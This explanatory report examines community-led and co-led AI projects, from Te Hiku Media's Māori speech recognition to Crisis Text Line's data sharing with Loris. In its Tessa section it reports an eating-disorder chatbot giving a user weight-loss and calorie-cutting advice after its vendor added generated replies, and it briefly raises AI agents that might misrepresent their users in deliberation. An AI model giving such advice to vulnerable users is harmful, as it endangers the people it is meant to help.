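Te Hiku belongs to five Far North tribes, or iwi, and has archived its Māori-language broadcasts since 1990. Its speech work began with Kōrero Māori ("Speak Māori"). Te Hiku worked with a local company, Dragonfly Data Science, to automate transcription for the project, according to Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*. *Power to the People?* (2022) reports that Māori speakers also recorded and labelled 300 hours of audio for it in ten days in 2018. A year later the government awarded Te Hiku $13 million for a larger language platform, Papa Reo, as Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform* announced.

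Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, describe who decides whether a model is ready. Three or four data scientists and engineers study its error rate. Two or three language and data specialists read what it wrote, and then everyone meets. If the specialists think the model isn't ready, it doesn't go into use. The model they held back went through this process:

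1. An earlier model lost text whenever a second person began to speak. The specialists made a 60-minute test from radio news segments, which switch between a presenter and interview clips.
2. The engineers joined recordings of different speakers together to make more training examples. The error rate fell.
3. The specialists found a new fault in the transcripts. Many native speakers in the region pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo". Earlier models had spelt such words correctly. The new one sometimes split them, turning *whakamua* (forward) into "haka mua", which is gibberish.
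4. The team held the model back. It suspected that 930 extra hours of English had taught the model to write "h" whenever it heard one, so it added about 90 hours of Māori with more regional variation and over 500 hours of synthetic speech that switches between languages.
5. The fault largely disappeared, the error rate fell again, and the model went into use.

The specialists accepted another fault, the model's new tendency to confuse *ko* and *kua*, two words that can open a sentence, because either word was grammatical in the sentences concerned. They were judging which errors Māori speakers would mind, which an error rate doesn't measure.

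Transcription accuracy is usually measured by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose a test has 1,000 words and the old model makes 120 errors. The new model fixes 60 of them but adds 20 new ones by misspelling every word that speakers pronounce in the northern way. Its error rate falls from 12% to 8%, even though it now misspells words pronounced the way its owners pronounce them.

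Over several versions, Te Hiku's word error rate on Māori fell from 27% to 10%. Training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000 over the same period and the engineers switched to a newer type of model, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the specialists. News reports give slightly higher accuracy. *Future-proofing te reo with data science* (Cleary, 2024) puts it at 92%, and Telkom University's *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values* (2026) adds a figure of 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English. Te Hiku built its own test set for Māori, so these numbers are more useful for comparing its versions with each other than with a rival's product.

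Te Hiku wants the technology to help restore the language. Leoni and colleagues don't measure whether it does, and its effect would be hard to isolate because schools, broadcasters and families are working towards the same goal.

Papa Reo is near the end of its funding, which RNZ, New Zealand's public radio broadcaster, describes as lasting seven years from 2020. Te Hiku will reuse the bilingual transcription in a climate research platform, according to *Te Reo Irirangi o Te Hiku o Te Ika*, a page from MBIE, the ministry that funds Papa Reo. Te Hiku's radio business looks less secure. The Spinoff's *New details emerge of Te Māngai Pāho's vision for Māori news* reports that the national Māori radio network, chaired by Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, had considered going to court over a possible loss of funding.

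### The guardianship licence

Te Hiku Media releases its tools under its Kaitiakitanga licence, named after the Māori word for guardianship. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, reports that the licence covers all of Te Hiku's partnerships with outside bodies. Customers of Kaituhi, Te Hiku's transcription service, remain the guardians of whatever they upload, but the terms forbid them from using the service to build Māori datasets or language models. Without that clause, a company could transcribe thousands of hours of speech with Kaituhi and train a competing model on the transcripts.

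Other organisations have begun to use the licence. Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* describes a government lab that made the licence its default for Māori cultural content, with Te Hiku's permission. The lab puts the licence wording inside each image, report or video so that the conditions stay with the file. Doing the same would have helped the three disability organisations whose special terms a hosting site could reduce to "CC BY-SA".

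The licence binds only people who accept it, so it can't stop a company from training on Māori speech it finds elsewhere. *Power to the People?* says that Māori had to take explicit steps to keep companies away from the 2018 recordings.

Te Hiku has accepted similar conditions itself. When it worked with RNZ's recordings, the terms barred any reuse that the two organisations had not agreed to and called for a review of how well the tools handled dialects and names that people no longer use.

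Keegan, a university researcher, has built a Māori voice model and is discussing with three other iwi how they might become its guardians, according to Telkom University's article. He thinks the model should belong with them and not with the university. A company has donated hosting and computing power for a year, after which somebody will have to pay for them. The iwi would gain control of the model's future uses but would have had less influence on how it was made.

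### Masakhane and Vavanagi

African researchers started Masakhane, a volunteer network for research on African languages, in 2019. Its members choose languages and tasks largely by volunteering to work on them. In 2020 they published translation benchmarks (test sentences and first models for others to improve on) for more than 30 African languages, with human evaluations for about a third of them. Later projects added datasets for tasks such as finding the names of people and places in news articles.

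These are resources for researchers, and the number of languages covered doesn't show how many people can now read a clinic leaflet in their own language. But engineers at a company or a ministry need a test set to tell whether a translation system works in Hausa. *Queer In AI* (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, 2023) lists Masakhane and Te Hiku among the groups that have widened participation in AI research.

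Smaller communities often have to start by collecting data. Hula, a language of Papua New Guinea, has about 10,000 speakers. *Vavanagi* (2026) presents a platform of the same name where speakers translate English sentences and record their voices, and elders review the results. Community members started, designed and built the platform, and they govern its data. The data is meant to support translation and speech recognition later, so the project has so far produced a dataset and a way of managing it. The paper also proposes a five-level scale of community involvement, from consultation to work that a community governs itself.

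### Queer in AI

The community and the technical experts are also the same people in Queer in AI, which began as an informal meeting at a large AI conference in 2017. It had a president and officers for two years, then dropped those roles, partly because no small group could represent such a varied community and partly because prominent organisers faced harassment. Members now propose and run projects on the messaging service Slack, where 45 of the 49 active channels are open to every member. The other four are private and deal with personal information.

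Control over money is much more centralised. Only one organiser may send PayPal payments, and the head of the parent charity, oSTEM, has to make every bank transfer and card payment. A core group of experienced organisers also has more influence than newcomers, which Ovalle and colleagues call an open problem.

Most of what the group has produced isn't AI:

- It paid application costs for 160 people applying to graduate school between 2020 and early 2023. The total was about $128,000, or $800 each.
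- It ran 13 workshops and 35 social events at AI conferences by the end of 2022.
- It built a tool that checks a paper's references against publication databases and flags outdated author names. This matters to transgender researchers, because an old citation can reveal a former name. The Association for Computational Linguistics added the tool to its system for final versions of papers.
- It wrote a guide to making conferences more inclusive, which by its own account has had "relatively modest adoption".

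Forty-six of the 160 aid recipients answered a survey. The money kept 40% of those who replied from skipping groceries or bills, and most could apply to more programmes, about six more on average. Those applications didn't necessarily lead to admission, however, and people who were happy with the grant may have been more likely to reply. Members rated how welcome they felt at 3.38 out of 5 for AI conferences and 4.16 for the group's own workshops. The workshop rating may be skewed because people who enjoy the workshops are more likely to attend them.

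The group's own organisers wrote the paper, and they are fairly self-critical. They report that volunteers are exhausted, that meeting times suit Europe and America, and that all activities require English. In 2022, $78,000 of the group's roughly $97,000 income came from corporate sponsors, some of which the organisers consider complicit in oppression. Their account ends in early 2023, so it doesn't cover whether the group has since solved any of these problems.

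### Finding news of killings

In the remaining projects, the community organisation or activist group worked with outside researchers. The closest of these partnerships is probably Data Against Feminicide. Feminicide is the killing of women because of their gender, and many activists keep their own records of it because governments neglect to. Their main source is the news, so they spend a lot of time reading about violent deaths to find feminicides.

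The project grew out of joint work by academics and activists. One of its researchers, Helena Suárez Val, has monitored such killings in Uruguay for more than ten years. *Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026) describes two AI-based tools that the project and its activist partners designed to help activists filter news reports and record details of cases. An email alert system that the project built for activists was still sending articles at the end of 2024. The paper doesn't specify who made the final design decisions.

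It also gives no figures for the tools' accuracy, number of users or time saved. Time saved would be fairly easy to measure by counting how many articles an activist opens to find ten relevant cases, with and without the alerts. The test would also need to count the cases the alerts miss, since a filter could also reduce reading time by leaving out articles about killings.

### Is it a success if nobody needs the tool?

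The same team then asked whether technology could improve how journalists write about these killings. News stories may blame the victim or treat each death as an isolated crime of passion. Between December 2024 and October 2025, Gao and colleagues ran three online workshops and a longer period of individual work with 79 people from 35 countries, most of them activists, journalists or researchers. The participants labelled good and bad practices in news articles to make a dataset that might later be used to train or test an AI tool.

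The researchers began the project and drafted the first list of labels from published guidelines. Participants then added a label for the use of the passive voice to excuse a killer, asked for photographs to be labelled as well as text, and pointed out that stories often concentrate on the perpetrator. They also found that "passionate outburst", an example of sensational language in the English list, had been mistranslated into Spanish as *crimen pasional*, a phrase historically used to excuse murder.

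The plan for a single worldwide list failed at the first workshop, where participants disagreed about, for example, whether a report should give the exact place of a killing. The researchers switched to separate Spanish and English workshops and aimed for what they call "tactical consensus", a working agreement good enough for one setting. This went well with the Spanish speakers, most of whom came from Latin America. It was harder in English, where participants from Kenya and Nepal shared little besides the language.

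The researchers decided how much to pay participants. The first workshop was unpaid. After that, participants received $60 for a workshop and its preparatory meeting, or $100 if they also led a group, and between $40 and $190 for labelling articles on their own. Gao and colleagues considered asking participants to help set the rates, but decided that budgets and university rules left participants too little to influence. That may have been right, but participants could still have said whether they preferred a flat fee or one that rose with the number of articles.

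Twenty-eight people then labelled articles individually, averaging 15.5 each, or about 430 sets of labels in total. In a feedback survey, participants gave an average of 4.6 out of 5 when asked whether they had learned something relevant to their work. Nobody measured whether news coverage had improved.

Participants had many ideas for possible tools but worried that AI would make stories alike or get facts wrong. One hoped that the work of labelling and prototyping would itself teach people to read the news critically, so that the AI system "may ultimately be unnecessary". Gao and colleagues, who had left open from the start whether to use AI, welcome this idea. They describe the project partly as a way to bring people together to think about the problem.

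That can reasonably be called a success. A journalist who has debated 15 articles with colleagues from other countries may write differently for the rest of her career, and no newsroom has to buy or maintain anything. The project also differs from those in which a partner wanted a working product but settled for lessons learned, because nobody here had promised a product.

But the project can't fail if it counts as a success whether or not it produces a tool. The group also hasn't refused AI. One participant expressed a hope, and the researchers are still testing technical approaches on the dataset. The workshops seem to have worked as a course for the people who attended. To find out whether they helped with the original problem, the team could use its own labels to compare stories that participating journalists wrote before and after the workshops, and see whether victim-blaming became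 rarer than in stories by colleagues who didn't attend.

### Smoke and smells in Pittsburgh

Pittsburgh residents living near industrial sites wanted evidence of the sites' emissions to show regulators. *Empowering Local Communities Using Artificial Intelligence* describes how university researchers built systems with them. Some residents told the researchers that scientists often treated them as experimental subjects, which made it hard even to start a conversation.

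For a system that detects smoke in video, residents chose which parts of the picture the software should examine. They also described how smoke behaves, and engineers turned the descriptions into features for the model. The residents' most technical decision was to favour precision (the share of alarms that are correct) over recall (the share of real events that set off an alarm).

Suppose a factory emits smoke 50 times in a week. One detector raises 30 alarms and gets 29 right, for a precision of 97% and a recall of 58%. Another raises 70 and gets 45 right, for a precision of 64% and a recall of 90%. The second finds more smoke, but its users have to sort out 25 false alarms instead of one. The Pittsburgh residents wanted to identify severe violations quickly, so the first kind suited them better. A hospital looking for early signs of sepsis might well choose a model like the second. The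 residents could make this choice without knowing how the model worked, because it depended on how they planned to use the results.

The researchers also built a model that predicts bad smells in the city and sends people notifications. Some kinds of notification were associated with more engagement, measured by smell reports and browsing of the data. But if the warnings prompt people to report smells, and engineers then retrain the model on those reports, it will partly learn from its own warnings.

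It is much harder to tell whether any of this led to cleaner air. The paper gives several reasons. People who helped build a system may overestimate what it achieved. Researchers can't randomly assign campaigns to neighbourhoods, and volunteers join or leave as they like. The system also fell short of residents' expectation that AI would determine whether a factory was breaking the rules. It could only spot smoke, and a person still had to check whether the smoke was illegal.

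### BizChat in a feminist makerspace

BizChat is much more recent, and the researchers who built it kept better records of its use. This web application uses a large language model to help small business owners write a business plan, which they often need for a grant or loan. *Towards Designing for Resilience* (Romero Lauro, Gautam and Kotturi, 2026) reports a test of BizChat with Prototype PGH, a feminist makerspace in Pittsburgh where members share equipment such as 3D printers and sewing machines.

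Prototype hosted and advised on the BizChat project but did not co-lead it. The researchers began the project after earlier workshops at another business centre, and they chose the task and the design. Prototype included BizChat in its training programme for new businesses in January 2025 and later invited the team back for three more workshops. Its staff checked that the generated plans would be useful in practice and commented on the findings. Prototype could presumably have stopped the workshops by not inviting the researchers back, but it did not control the application or its code.

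Individual users had one firm right, which was to use all of BizChat without letting the researchers study their data. Of the 48 users, 18 refused to share theirs. If access had depended on consent, some of those 18 would probably have gone without the tool or agreed reluctantly. But their refusal means the researchers know nothing about how more than a third of users fared with the tool.

The study covers 30 people, but most of its figures come from fewer. Sessions averaged 32 minutes among 26 of them. The logs recorded editing for 20 people, who made fewer than one manual edit each, on average, after BizChat drafted their plan. Only four people completed the survey at the end, so most of the evidence comes from interviews with ten people.

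Two interviewees said that a plan which had once taken six months now took an hour or even minutes. This is the only report of time saved in these cases, and it overstates the saving, because six months was how long an earlier plan took from start to finish, probably alongside many other jobs, while the hour produced a first draft. One of the two, a jewellery and clothing designer, used her plan to get into a major fashion event. She needed a friend's help to finish the financial projections, but the draft gave her something to show the friend.

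Others were less sure that speed was good. An adviser to small businesses said that a polished plan doesn't help someone who lacks the skills to run the business. She also worried that BizChat might invent details that nobody would question because they sounded right. She did think the questions BizChat asks at the start could make people reflect, perhaps even on whether they wanted a business at all. But BizChat skips the questions if it finds enough information on the owner's website, so owners of the most established businesses may have reflected less than others. One man with 15 years' experience had come to plan for an uncertain future and received a finished document almost at once.

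The researchers advertised the workshops as business planning rather than AI training to avoid frightening people off. This seems to have worked, but one community partner objected that it wasn't transparent enough. A co-leader could have settled that question before the advertising began.

BizChat was still free to use when the paper came out in April 2026. Two participants wanted to run their own workshops, which would move the project closer to being community-led. General chatbots can also draft a business plan, but one user preferred BizChat because it guided her, while with ChatGPT she had to know what to ask.

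### Workshops that researchers led

Two other studies from 2026 also discuss co-design, but both stopped well before a system was in use. *AMINA* (Mokhberi, Das and Ahmed, 2026) examines charitable groups run by Iranian immigrants. Many of these groups organise in Telegram chats and aren't officially registered, so they can't use online services meant for registered charities. The researchers, all at universities, interviewed 27 people from such groups and drew up four design goals. They then held one co-design session and built a detailed prototype of an AI assistant, AMINA, which they showed to seven people.

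The sequence gave participants real influence over the content. For example, their complaints about registration led to the goal of recognising informal groups. But the researchers had framed the study around AI, and they turned the interviews into goals before the co-design session. Seven interviews about a prototype can show that people find an idea promising, but not that it would save anyone time, so Mokhberi and colleagues write of AMINA's "potential" to reduce the work of reporting.

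The other study, *Collectively Reimagining Artificial Intelligence With Marginalized Communities* (Oluwatuyi, Pillay and colleagues, 2026), involved three full-day workshops with 24 people in Ocean View, a low-income community in Cape Town. Attendance fell over the series. Participants imagined future AI systems and wanted them to use the local language and culture and to improve people's chances of earning a living. The workshops produced speculative designs, which are objects and ideas that help people discuss a possible future. Nobody planned to build these designs, so there was no accuracy to measure.

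The local organisation helped plan and run the workshops, so this project belongs above the bottom of a ladder of participation. Art Vibrations Inc. II is a youth arts group that was already developing an internet radio station with the university. Its founder and the head of its journalism division co-wrote the paper. After completing training in research ethics, they helped write the workshop plans, set the criteria for taking part, chose participants and led sessions. The researchers also took the group's schedule into account when they moved the third workshop.

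Art Vibrations shared control of a study, while Prototype PGH had a working AI system in its building but less control over it. If the radio station uses one of the designs, Art Vibrations' experience of running the study could help it negotiate. If not, Ocean View's three long weekend days of work and good ideas will have contributed only to a research paper.

### What the cases share

The table leaves out Vavanagi and Keegan's voice model, which are at too early a stage to compare.

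| Project | Who began it | The community's firmest decision | Best result reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku Media | Broadcaster owned by five iwi | Whether to release a model | Word error rate down from 27% to 10% |
| Masakhane | African researchers | Which languages and tasks to work on | Benchmarks for more than 30 languages |
| Queer in AI | Its members | Which programmes to run | 160 people given help with application costs |
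| Data Against Feminicide tools | Academics and activists | Unclear | Two tools, with no published figures in the 2026 paper |
| Annotation workshops | Researchers | Changes to the list of labels | About 430 sets of labels |
| Pittsburgh smoke detection | Residents and researchers | Where to look, and which errors matter | A working system for collecting evidence |
| BizChat | Researchers | Whether to host it | Drafting time of an hour, according to two users |
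| AMINA | Researchers | None that was binding | A prototype |
| Cape Town workshops | Researchers and a youth arts group | How to run the study | Speculative designs |

Nearly all of these projects built on recordings or relationships that existed before the AI work began. Te Hiku had decades of recordings. The core of the Data Against Feminicide team had worked together for five years. One of BizChat's developers had been a dues-paying member of the makerspace since 2017, and Art Vibrations already had a project with the university. A new partnership that copies the workshops without this history may get a different result.

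The groups with the most authority tend to have their own technical expertise. Masakhane and Queer in AI consist largely of researchers, and Te Hiku hired its engineers. It would be hard for a tenants' organisation with three employees to follow their example. The Pittsburgh project is more encouraging, because residents did not need to write code to decide which mistakes the software should avoid.

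The projects largely measured what was easy to count, such as error rates, sessions and applications, rather than fluent speakers, successful businesses or clean air. Te Hiku has the best numbers, but even those are about the model. The projects may have had wider effects, but the evidence for them is mostly testimony.

### The projects nobody writes up

The people who ran these projects also wrote most of the accounts of them. They know the details, and several are candid about what went wrong. Leoni and colleagues, for instance, explain how their own training data probably broke a model. But these problems occurred in projects that continued. Projects that collapse are probably less likely to be written up, because the grant has usually ended, the students have moved on, and a charity has little reason to describe a failure that future funders might read about. Gao and colleagues note that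 few examples of close attention to the friction involved exist, even in published work.

If people write up successes more often than failures, published accounts can badly overstate how often community-led projects succeed. For example, if 20 out of 100 projects succeed, and people write up 80% of the successes and 10% of the failures, readers will find 16 successes and 8 failures. They will conclude that two-thirds of such projects work, when the true figure is one in five. These numbers are invented, but any large gap between the two write-up rates would have a similar effect.

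The same gap makes it risky to draw lessons from what the surviving projects have in common. Long relationships appear in almost all of these cases and may well be necessary, but many abandoned projects could have had them too. To find out, researchers would need a list of projects made when the projects began, so they could check what happened to each one a few years later.

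## Does an organisation's leadership give the community a say?

Some failures become public, often because somebody complains. Two well-documented ones happened at American non-profits that were in charge of the technology, at least on paper. Crisis Text Line shared conversations between its counsellors and people in crisis with a company that makes customer service software. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) promoted a chatbot that gave dieting advice. Both cases support the objection that co-leadership can give an organisation authority without giving it to the people the organisation serves.

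### The representation objection

The argument runs as follows:

1. People should have a say in the systems that affect them, which is why a community organisation should share authority over those systems.
2. The organisation's leaders may have different interests from the people it serves.
3. So giving the leaders authority need not give those people a say.

The opening claim is only part of the case for co-leadership. The invented tenants' organisation would know that landlords change locks even if its leaders represented nobody, and that knowledge would still improve the model. The objection therefore casts doubt on the idea that a project is fair to tenants because a tenants' organisation helped to run it, but not on the practical reasons for co-leadership.

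A community organisation and the people it serves can honestly disagree because their interests differ. An organisation that needs a grant next year might find it easier to get one after a successful AI project, but a tenant who rang its hotline may not want anyone to train a model on her call.

Giving an organisation's leaders a say need not give the community one, even if their interests are identical, because leaders can make good decisions for people without asking them. People have a say only if they can instruct the leaders, replace them or overrule them. The unions in early Scandinavian participatory design had members to answer to, but a charity whose directors choose their own successors may not answer to anyone it serves. One clear case is enough to prove that leaders can have a say when the community doesn't, but it wouldn't show how often this happens.

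### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line's volunteers answer text messages from people in crisis. In January 2022 the news site Politico reported that the non-profit had shared anonymised conversations with Loris.ai, a for-profit company it had helped create. Loris used the conversations to develop AI that helps customer service agents understand how customers feel, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*.

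The board made the decision. One of its founding directors, the technology researcher danah boyd, described it in a public account, *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (boyd, 2022). According to boyd, the founder proposed earning money by teaching companies the skills that counsellors learn. The directors worried that this would distract from the crisis service, so they let the founder start a separate company, Loris. Crisis Text Line kept a significant share in it and the right to a board seat. The directors had turned down offers to buy the data outright, and they refused to give Loris full access to their systems, but they agreed to controlled access to conversations with the personal details removed.

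Some directors hoped that dividends or a sale of the shares would pay for crisis work. boyd's reason for voting in favour was that training more people to handle crises might reduce the need for a crisis line, but boyd now regrets the vote. Texters had no vote. They received a link to terms of service, which boyd knew nobody in crisis would read.

Reierson (2024), in *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”*, uses archived web pages and public records to trace a change in Crisis Text Line's position on commercial use of its data. In February 2016 the organisation promised researchers and the public on its website "no commercial use. Never ever ever." By the end of July 2017 that promise was gone. Loris was created that November and received its licence to use the data in January 2018. The same person was chief executive of both organisations.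 Reierson is a former volunteer who campaigns for reform at Crisis Text Line, but anyone can check these dates.

Crisis Text Line denies that it acted secretly or profited. It had announced Loris in a blog post, quoted by Truth or Fiction, that described the company as "a new path to sustainability" for non-profits. Its current chief executive, Trujillo (2025), writes in *Response From Crisis Text Line to “Commentary on ‘Protecting User Privacy’”* that the organisation never sold personally identifiable information and made no money from the relationship. Trujillo discloses having previously sat on Crisis Text Line's board and worked for Omidyar Network, which invested in Loris. None of these accounts reports that anyone identified a texter from the data.

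The licence was four years old when Politico published its story, and the data sharing officially ended three days later. Employees had raised concerns about data practices, among many other concerns, in June 2020. As board chair, boyd put other problems first, although the board did freeze the agreement. After the story, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, a US regulator, asked the non-profit to end the arrangement. Later the same evening, it announced that it had done so, according to Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices*.

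Crisis Text Line's *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* (2022) attributes the reversal to "our community's concerns". That community included volunteers and outside experts, but nobody seems to have found out separately what texters thought. Texters may have objected more than anyone, or they may have cared mainly that someone replied to them late at night.

Giving the organisation more authority wouldn't have helped the community. If Crisis Text Line had been working with a university under an agreement that included a veto and a stopping rule, its board would still have controlled both.

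### Tessa

NEDA had less control over its technology. It paid for researchers, led partly by Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft of Washington University, to build Tessa, a chatbot meant to help prevent eating disorders. Their version could only choose from prewritten replies. The company Cass ran it for free.

In March 2023 NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, told helpline volunteers by email that the organisation would close the helpline and "pivot" to AI-assisted technology, including the chatbot Tessa. WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot* reports that nearly 70,000 people had used the helpline in the previous year. CBS News reports that the decision came after helpline employees voted to unionise, though the timing doesn't prove a motive. Fortune (2023) reported that Tessa would completely replace the human staff on 1 June. Thompson later said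 that closing the helpline and using the chatbot were separate decisions that people had conflated, which is hard to reconcile with her March email.

Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had lived with an eating disorder since childhood, tried Tessa that May. It told her she could lose one to two pounds a week and should eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. She posted about it and sent NEDA screenshots. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reported conflicting accounts of how Tessa came to give this advice.

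| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Restrict Tessa to prewritten replies | The researchers |
| Close the helpline and promote Tessa | NEDA's leadership |
| Add a feature that generates new replies | Cass, which says NEDA's contract covered the change; NEDA says that nobody told it and that it would have refused |
| Tell users to avoid "unhealthy" snacks | Disputed: Cass says this was prewritten text, and Fitzsimmons-Craft denies that her team wrote it |
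| Take Tessa down | NEDA, less than 24 hours after receiving Maxwell's screenshots |

Cass's account implies that NEDA agreed to the new feature without understanding it, while NEDA's implies that its supplier rebuilt the chatbot without asking. Under either account, the people who might use Tessa had no part in the decision. The reports establish that Tessa gave dangerous advice, but not how many people received or followed it.

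The change to the software and the closure of the helpline call for different remedies. NEDA could have prevented the software change with a contract that required regular tests and NEDA's approval of any changes. Closing the helpline was NEDA's own choice, and better control over Cass would not have helped the people who relied on the helpline. Thompson defended NEDA's choices by pointing to its limited resources. That may well be true, but helpline users might have preferred to lose some other programme.

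### Participation-washing and co-optation

The Loris data also raises the question of what counts as taking part. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) describe three kinds of participation. Participation as work includes labelling pictures and solving the picture puzzles that websites use to block bots. People often do this without being paid, giving consent or even knowing they are doing it. Participation as consultation is short-term and can turn into a performance, for example when a city requires a workshop before it grants a building permit. Participation as justice is a long partnership that benefits both sides, which they think is very hard to achieve in a company.

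By this account, texters did take part in building Loris's software, as unpaid workers. *Power to the People?* takes a stricter view, that people participate only if they know they are doing so. The disagreement is mostly about what "participation" means, but the wider definition would allow participation-washing, because a company could truthfully describe a model as the product of millions of participants when none of them had any influence on it.

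Co-optation is a related problem in which participation is real, but somebody more powerful uses it for their own ends. *Power to the People?* gives the example of colonial Africa in the 1920s, where the British ruled through local chiefs and used the chiefs' authority to claim legitimacy. A community organisation can end up in a similar position if an outside company uses people's trust in it to present the organisation's agreement as theirs. The word "community" can make this harder to notice, because it hides differences in power between the people it covers.

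Crisis Text Line had a Data Ethics Committee of outside academics and technology experts, who assessed researchers' requests for data. Several of them co-wrote a 2019 paper about ethical data sharing for non-commercial research. The committee was apparently not consulted about Loris, according to Eysenbach (2025), in *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent*, an editorial in the journal that published the paper. Reierson points out that Crisis Text Line still cited the paper in its defence the day after Politico's story, although the paper was about a different kind of sharing.

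Sloane and colleagues also explain why early participation can lose its value. A team may consult people carefully while building a product, then sell it in new places without consulting anyone there, because software profits come from reaching more users at little extra cost. The researchers recommend asking people for consent, letting them opt out and paying those who contribute. They also propose a searchable database of failed participation, which would help with the shortage of published failures.

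### The legibility trap

Pandey and Saxena (2026) argue in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* that official consultation can absorb opposition even when officials are sincere, through a mechanism they call the "legibility trap". A public agency has to show that it consulted people, so it records whatever fits its forms, such as attendance, the number of meetings and comments on data security. It sets these categories before anyone speaks. The objection that the system shouldn't exist doesn't fit them, so the agency either leaves it out or records it as one preference among many.

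Pandey and Saxena examined 22 documents about three American systems. They coded who speaks in each document, how it describes what people contributed, how it justifies decisions, and where community voices appear. They also noted what community groups had said elsewhere that was missing from the official version.

One of the systems is Allegheny County's child welfare screening tool. The county's FAQ calls community engagement a priority and counts six meetings about the project. Another document lists the outsiders consulted: service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. The documents describe families as sources of data but never as participants. This is an example of the representation objection, since organisations that work with families took the families' place.

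Pandey and Saxena go further and argue that the process filtered out a challenge to the tool's premise. The challenge was that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger to children. Their evidence for this filtering is weaker. They planned to include a community group's document for each case, but they list none for Allegheny, and they take the challenge from separate research with affected families. The records therefore show that families were absent, but not that officials heard their challenge and left it out.

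In Detroit, opponents of police facial recognition were able to address the city council. The police had signed a contract for the technology in 2017 without public input or the council's approval, and a coalition of civil rights groups organised against it. At a council meeting in September 2020, the organiser Tawana Petty said that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council extended the contract, and a councilmember who spoke about the vote said that victims of crime wanted every available tool.

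A year later the council passed an ordinance that required a public hearing and a vote before the police could adopt new surveillance technology. It made an exception for "exigent circumstances", which the police could define themselves. Petty called this a slippery slope and described herself as "beyond exhausted". Pandey and Saxena regard such exhaustion as a harm in itself, because people who repeatedly speak and get no real answer become less able to act politically.

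Petty may simply have lost a vote. The councilmembers were elected, and they may have understood her and disagreed. Pandey and Saxena would answer that an ordinary vote isn't a fair test, because residents under police surveillance don't have equal standing with the government that watches them. Their evidence can't settle this, partly because their account of the meeting comes from a local radio station's report, which includes only what a journalist selected and may differ from what the council recorded or considered.

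Oakland did better at giving residents a say. After residents organised against a surveillance centre, the city set up a Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016. A later ordinance allows the council to approve surveillance technology only after considering the commission's recommendation and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena credit four features: the power to refuse was in law before any consultation began, the commission was independent of the police, the city had to justify the technology, and reviews took place every year.

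Even so, the commission consisted of nine volunteers with no full-time staff. A 2021 lawsuit alleged that the police and the City Attorney's Office had failed to give the commission documents it had asked for. The commission also has no veto, because the council makes the final decision, but the council can't lawfully go ahead without hearing from it.

Three cases chosen for their differences can illustrate a mechanism but can't show how common it is. Pandey and Saxena say they would be proved wrong by a co-design process that held a working public system to account without any outside legal authority, and they found none. Amsterdam's scan bike partly meets that test, since residents changed the design without such authority. But they couldn't stop the project, and Pandey and Saxena expect agencies to filter out demands to stop.

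A community organisation can filter objections in the same way. If tenants spend an evening arguing that nobody should score households at all, and the organisation tells the steering group that "tenants raised concerns about privacy", the engineers will add a password without learning that tenants object to the scoring itself.

### Giving people a say of their own

Crisis Text Line (2026) announced in August that it would help Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute write standards for how AI products respond to self-harm, suicidality and emotional manipulation. The institute expects to publish them in late 2026 or early 2027. In this work, the non-profit will again be speaking for young people. It has learned a great deal from millions of conversations, but knowing how young people express distress doesn't give it their permission to speak for them. It, or any organisation in its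 position, could give them more of a say in several ways.

The most direct way to give the community a say is to let users choose representatives, perhaps with rotating seats so that nobody becomes a permanent insider. Crisis Text Line's *Welcoming our New Board Members* (2020) introduced a psychologist, a company's head of diversity and a tribal supreme court justice, as part of an effort to serve texters of every background. Such appointments can make a board more like its users, but the users still don't choose its members. The tenants' organisation could hold a vote, but an election would be difficult for Crisis Text Line, whose users are anonymous and may text only once. A paid panel of former texters with changing membership would be more practical.

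Masakhane, the African language network, makes its meeting agendas public and has members vote on them, according to *Power to the People?*. This works partly because members do the research themselves. Queer in AI, by contrast, gave up its officers partly because they couldn't represent everyone.

If several organisations are involved, the others may notice what the leading one has missed. This happened by accident with Tessa. In October 2022, seven months before Maxwell's screenshots, the director of another eating disorder charity complained about the advice on "unhealthy" snacks. That text quickly disappeared, but the charity had no power to demand a wider check. Allegheny County consulted several organisations and still left out the families, so adding more helps only if they bring in different people or have the authority to act. Each additional organisation also adds to the burden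 on staff.

Direct channels, which bypass the organisation's leaders, are the most widely tried because they are cheap. Crisis Text Line invites feedback at the end of every text conversation, according to its *Data Philosophy*. Feedback can reveal a problem, but nobody has to act on it. Open invitations also tend to miss the people who are worst off, according to *Power to the People?*, because they may lack the time, literacy or contacts to respond.

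*Habermolt* (2026) explores a new channel in which AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. This could include people who can't attend meetings. But an agent that misrepresents its user might distort the result without the user finding out, while the process appears to have involved everybody. A teenager in crisis who didn't choose their current spokesperson wouldn't have chosen the agent either, and the agent would be harder to question.

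Publishing the reasons for a decision makes it easier to challenge, if people see them in time. Crisis Text Line was open about Loris's existence, and boyd's account is unusually frank, but it appeared four years after the licence. It would have been more useful for the organisation to explain in 2017 why it was dropping its promise about commercial use, and to wait for objections before signing anything. Users still get little warning of changes, because a new version of Crisis Text Line's *Privacy Policy* takes effect as soon as the organisation posts it. Pandey and Saxena also want agencies to publish dissent and any demands not to use a system, which would make it harder to recast a refusal as a "concern".

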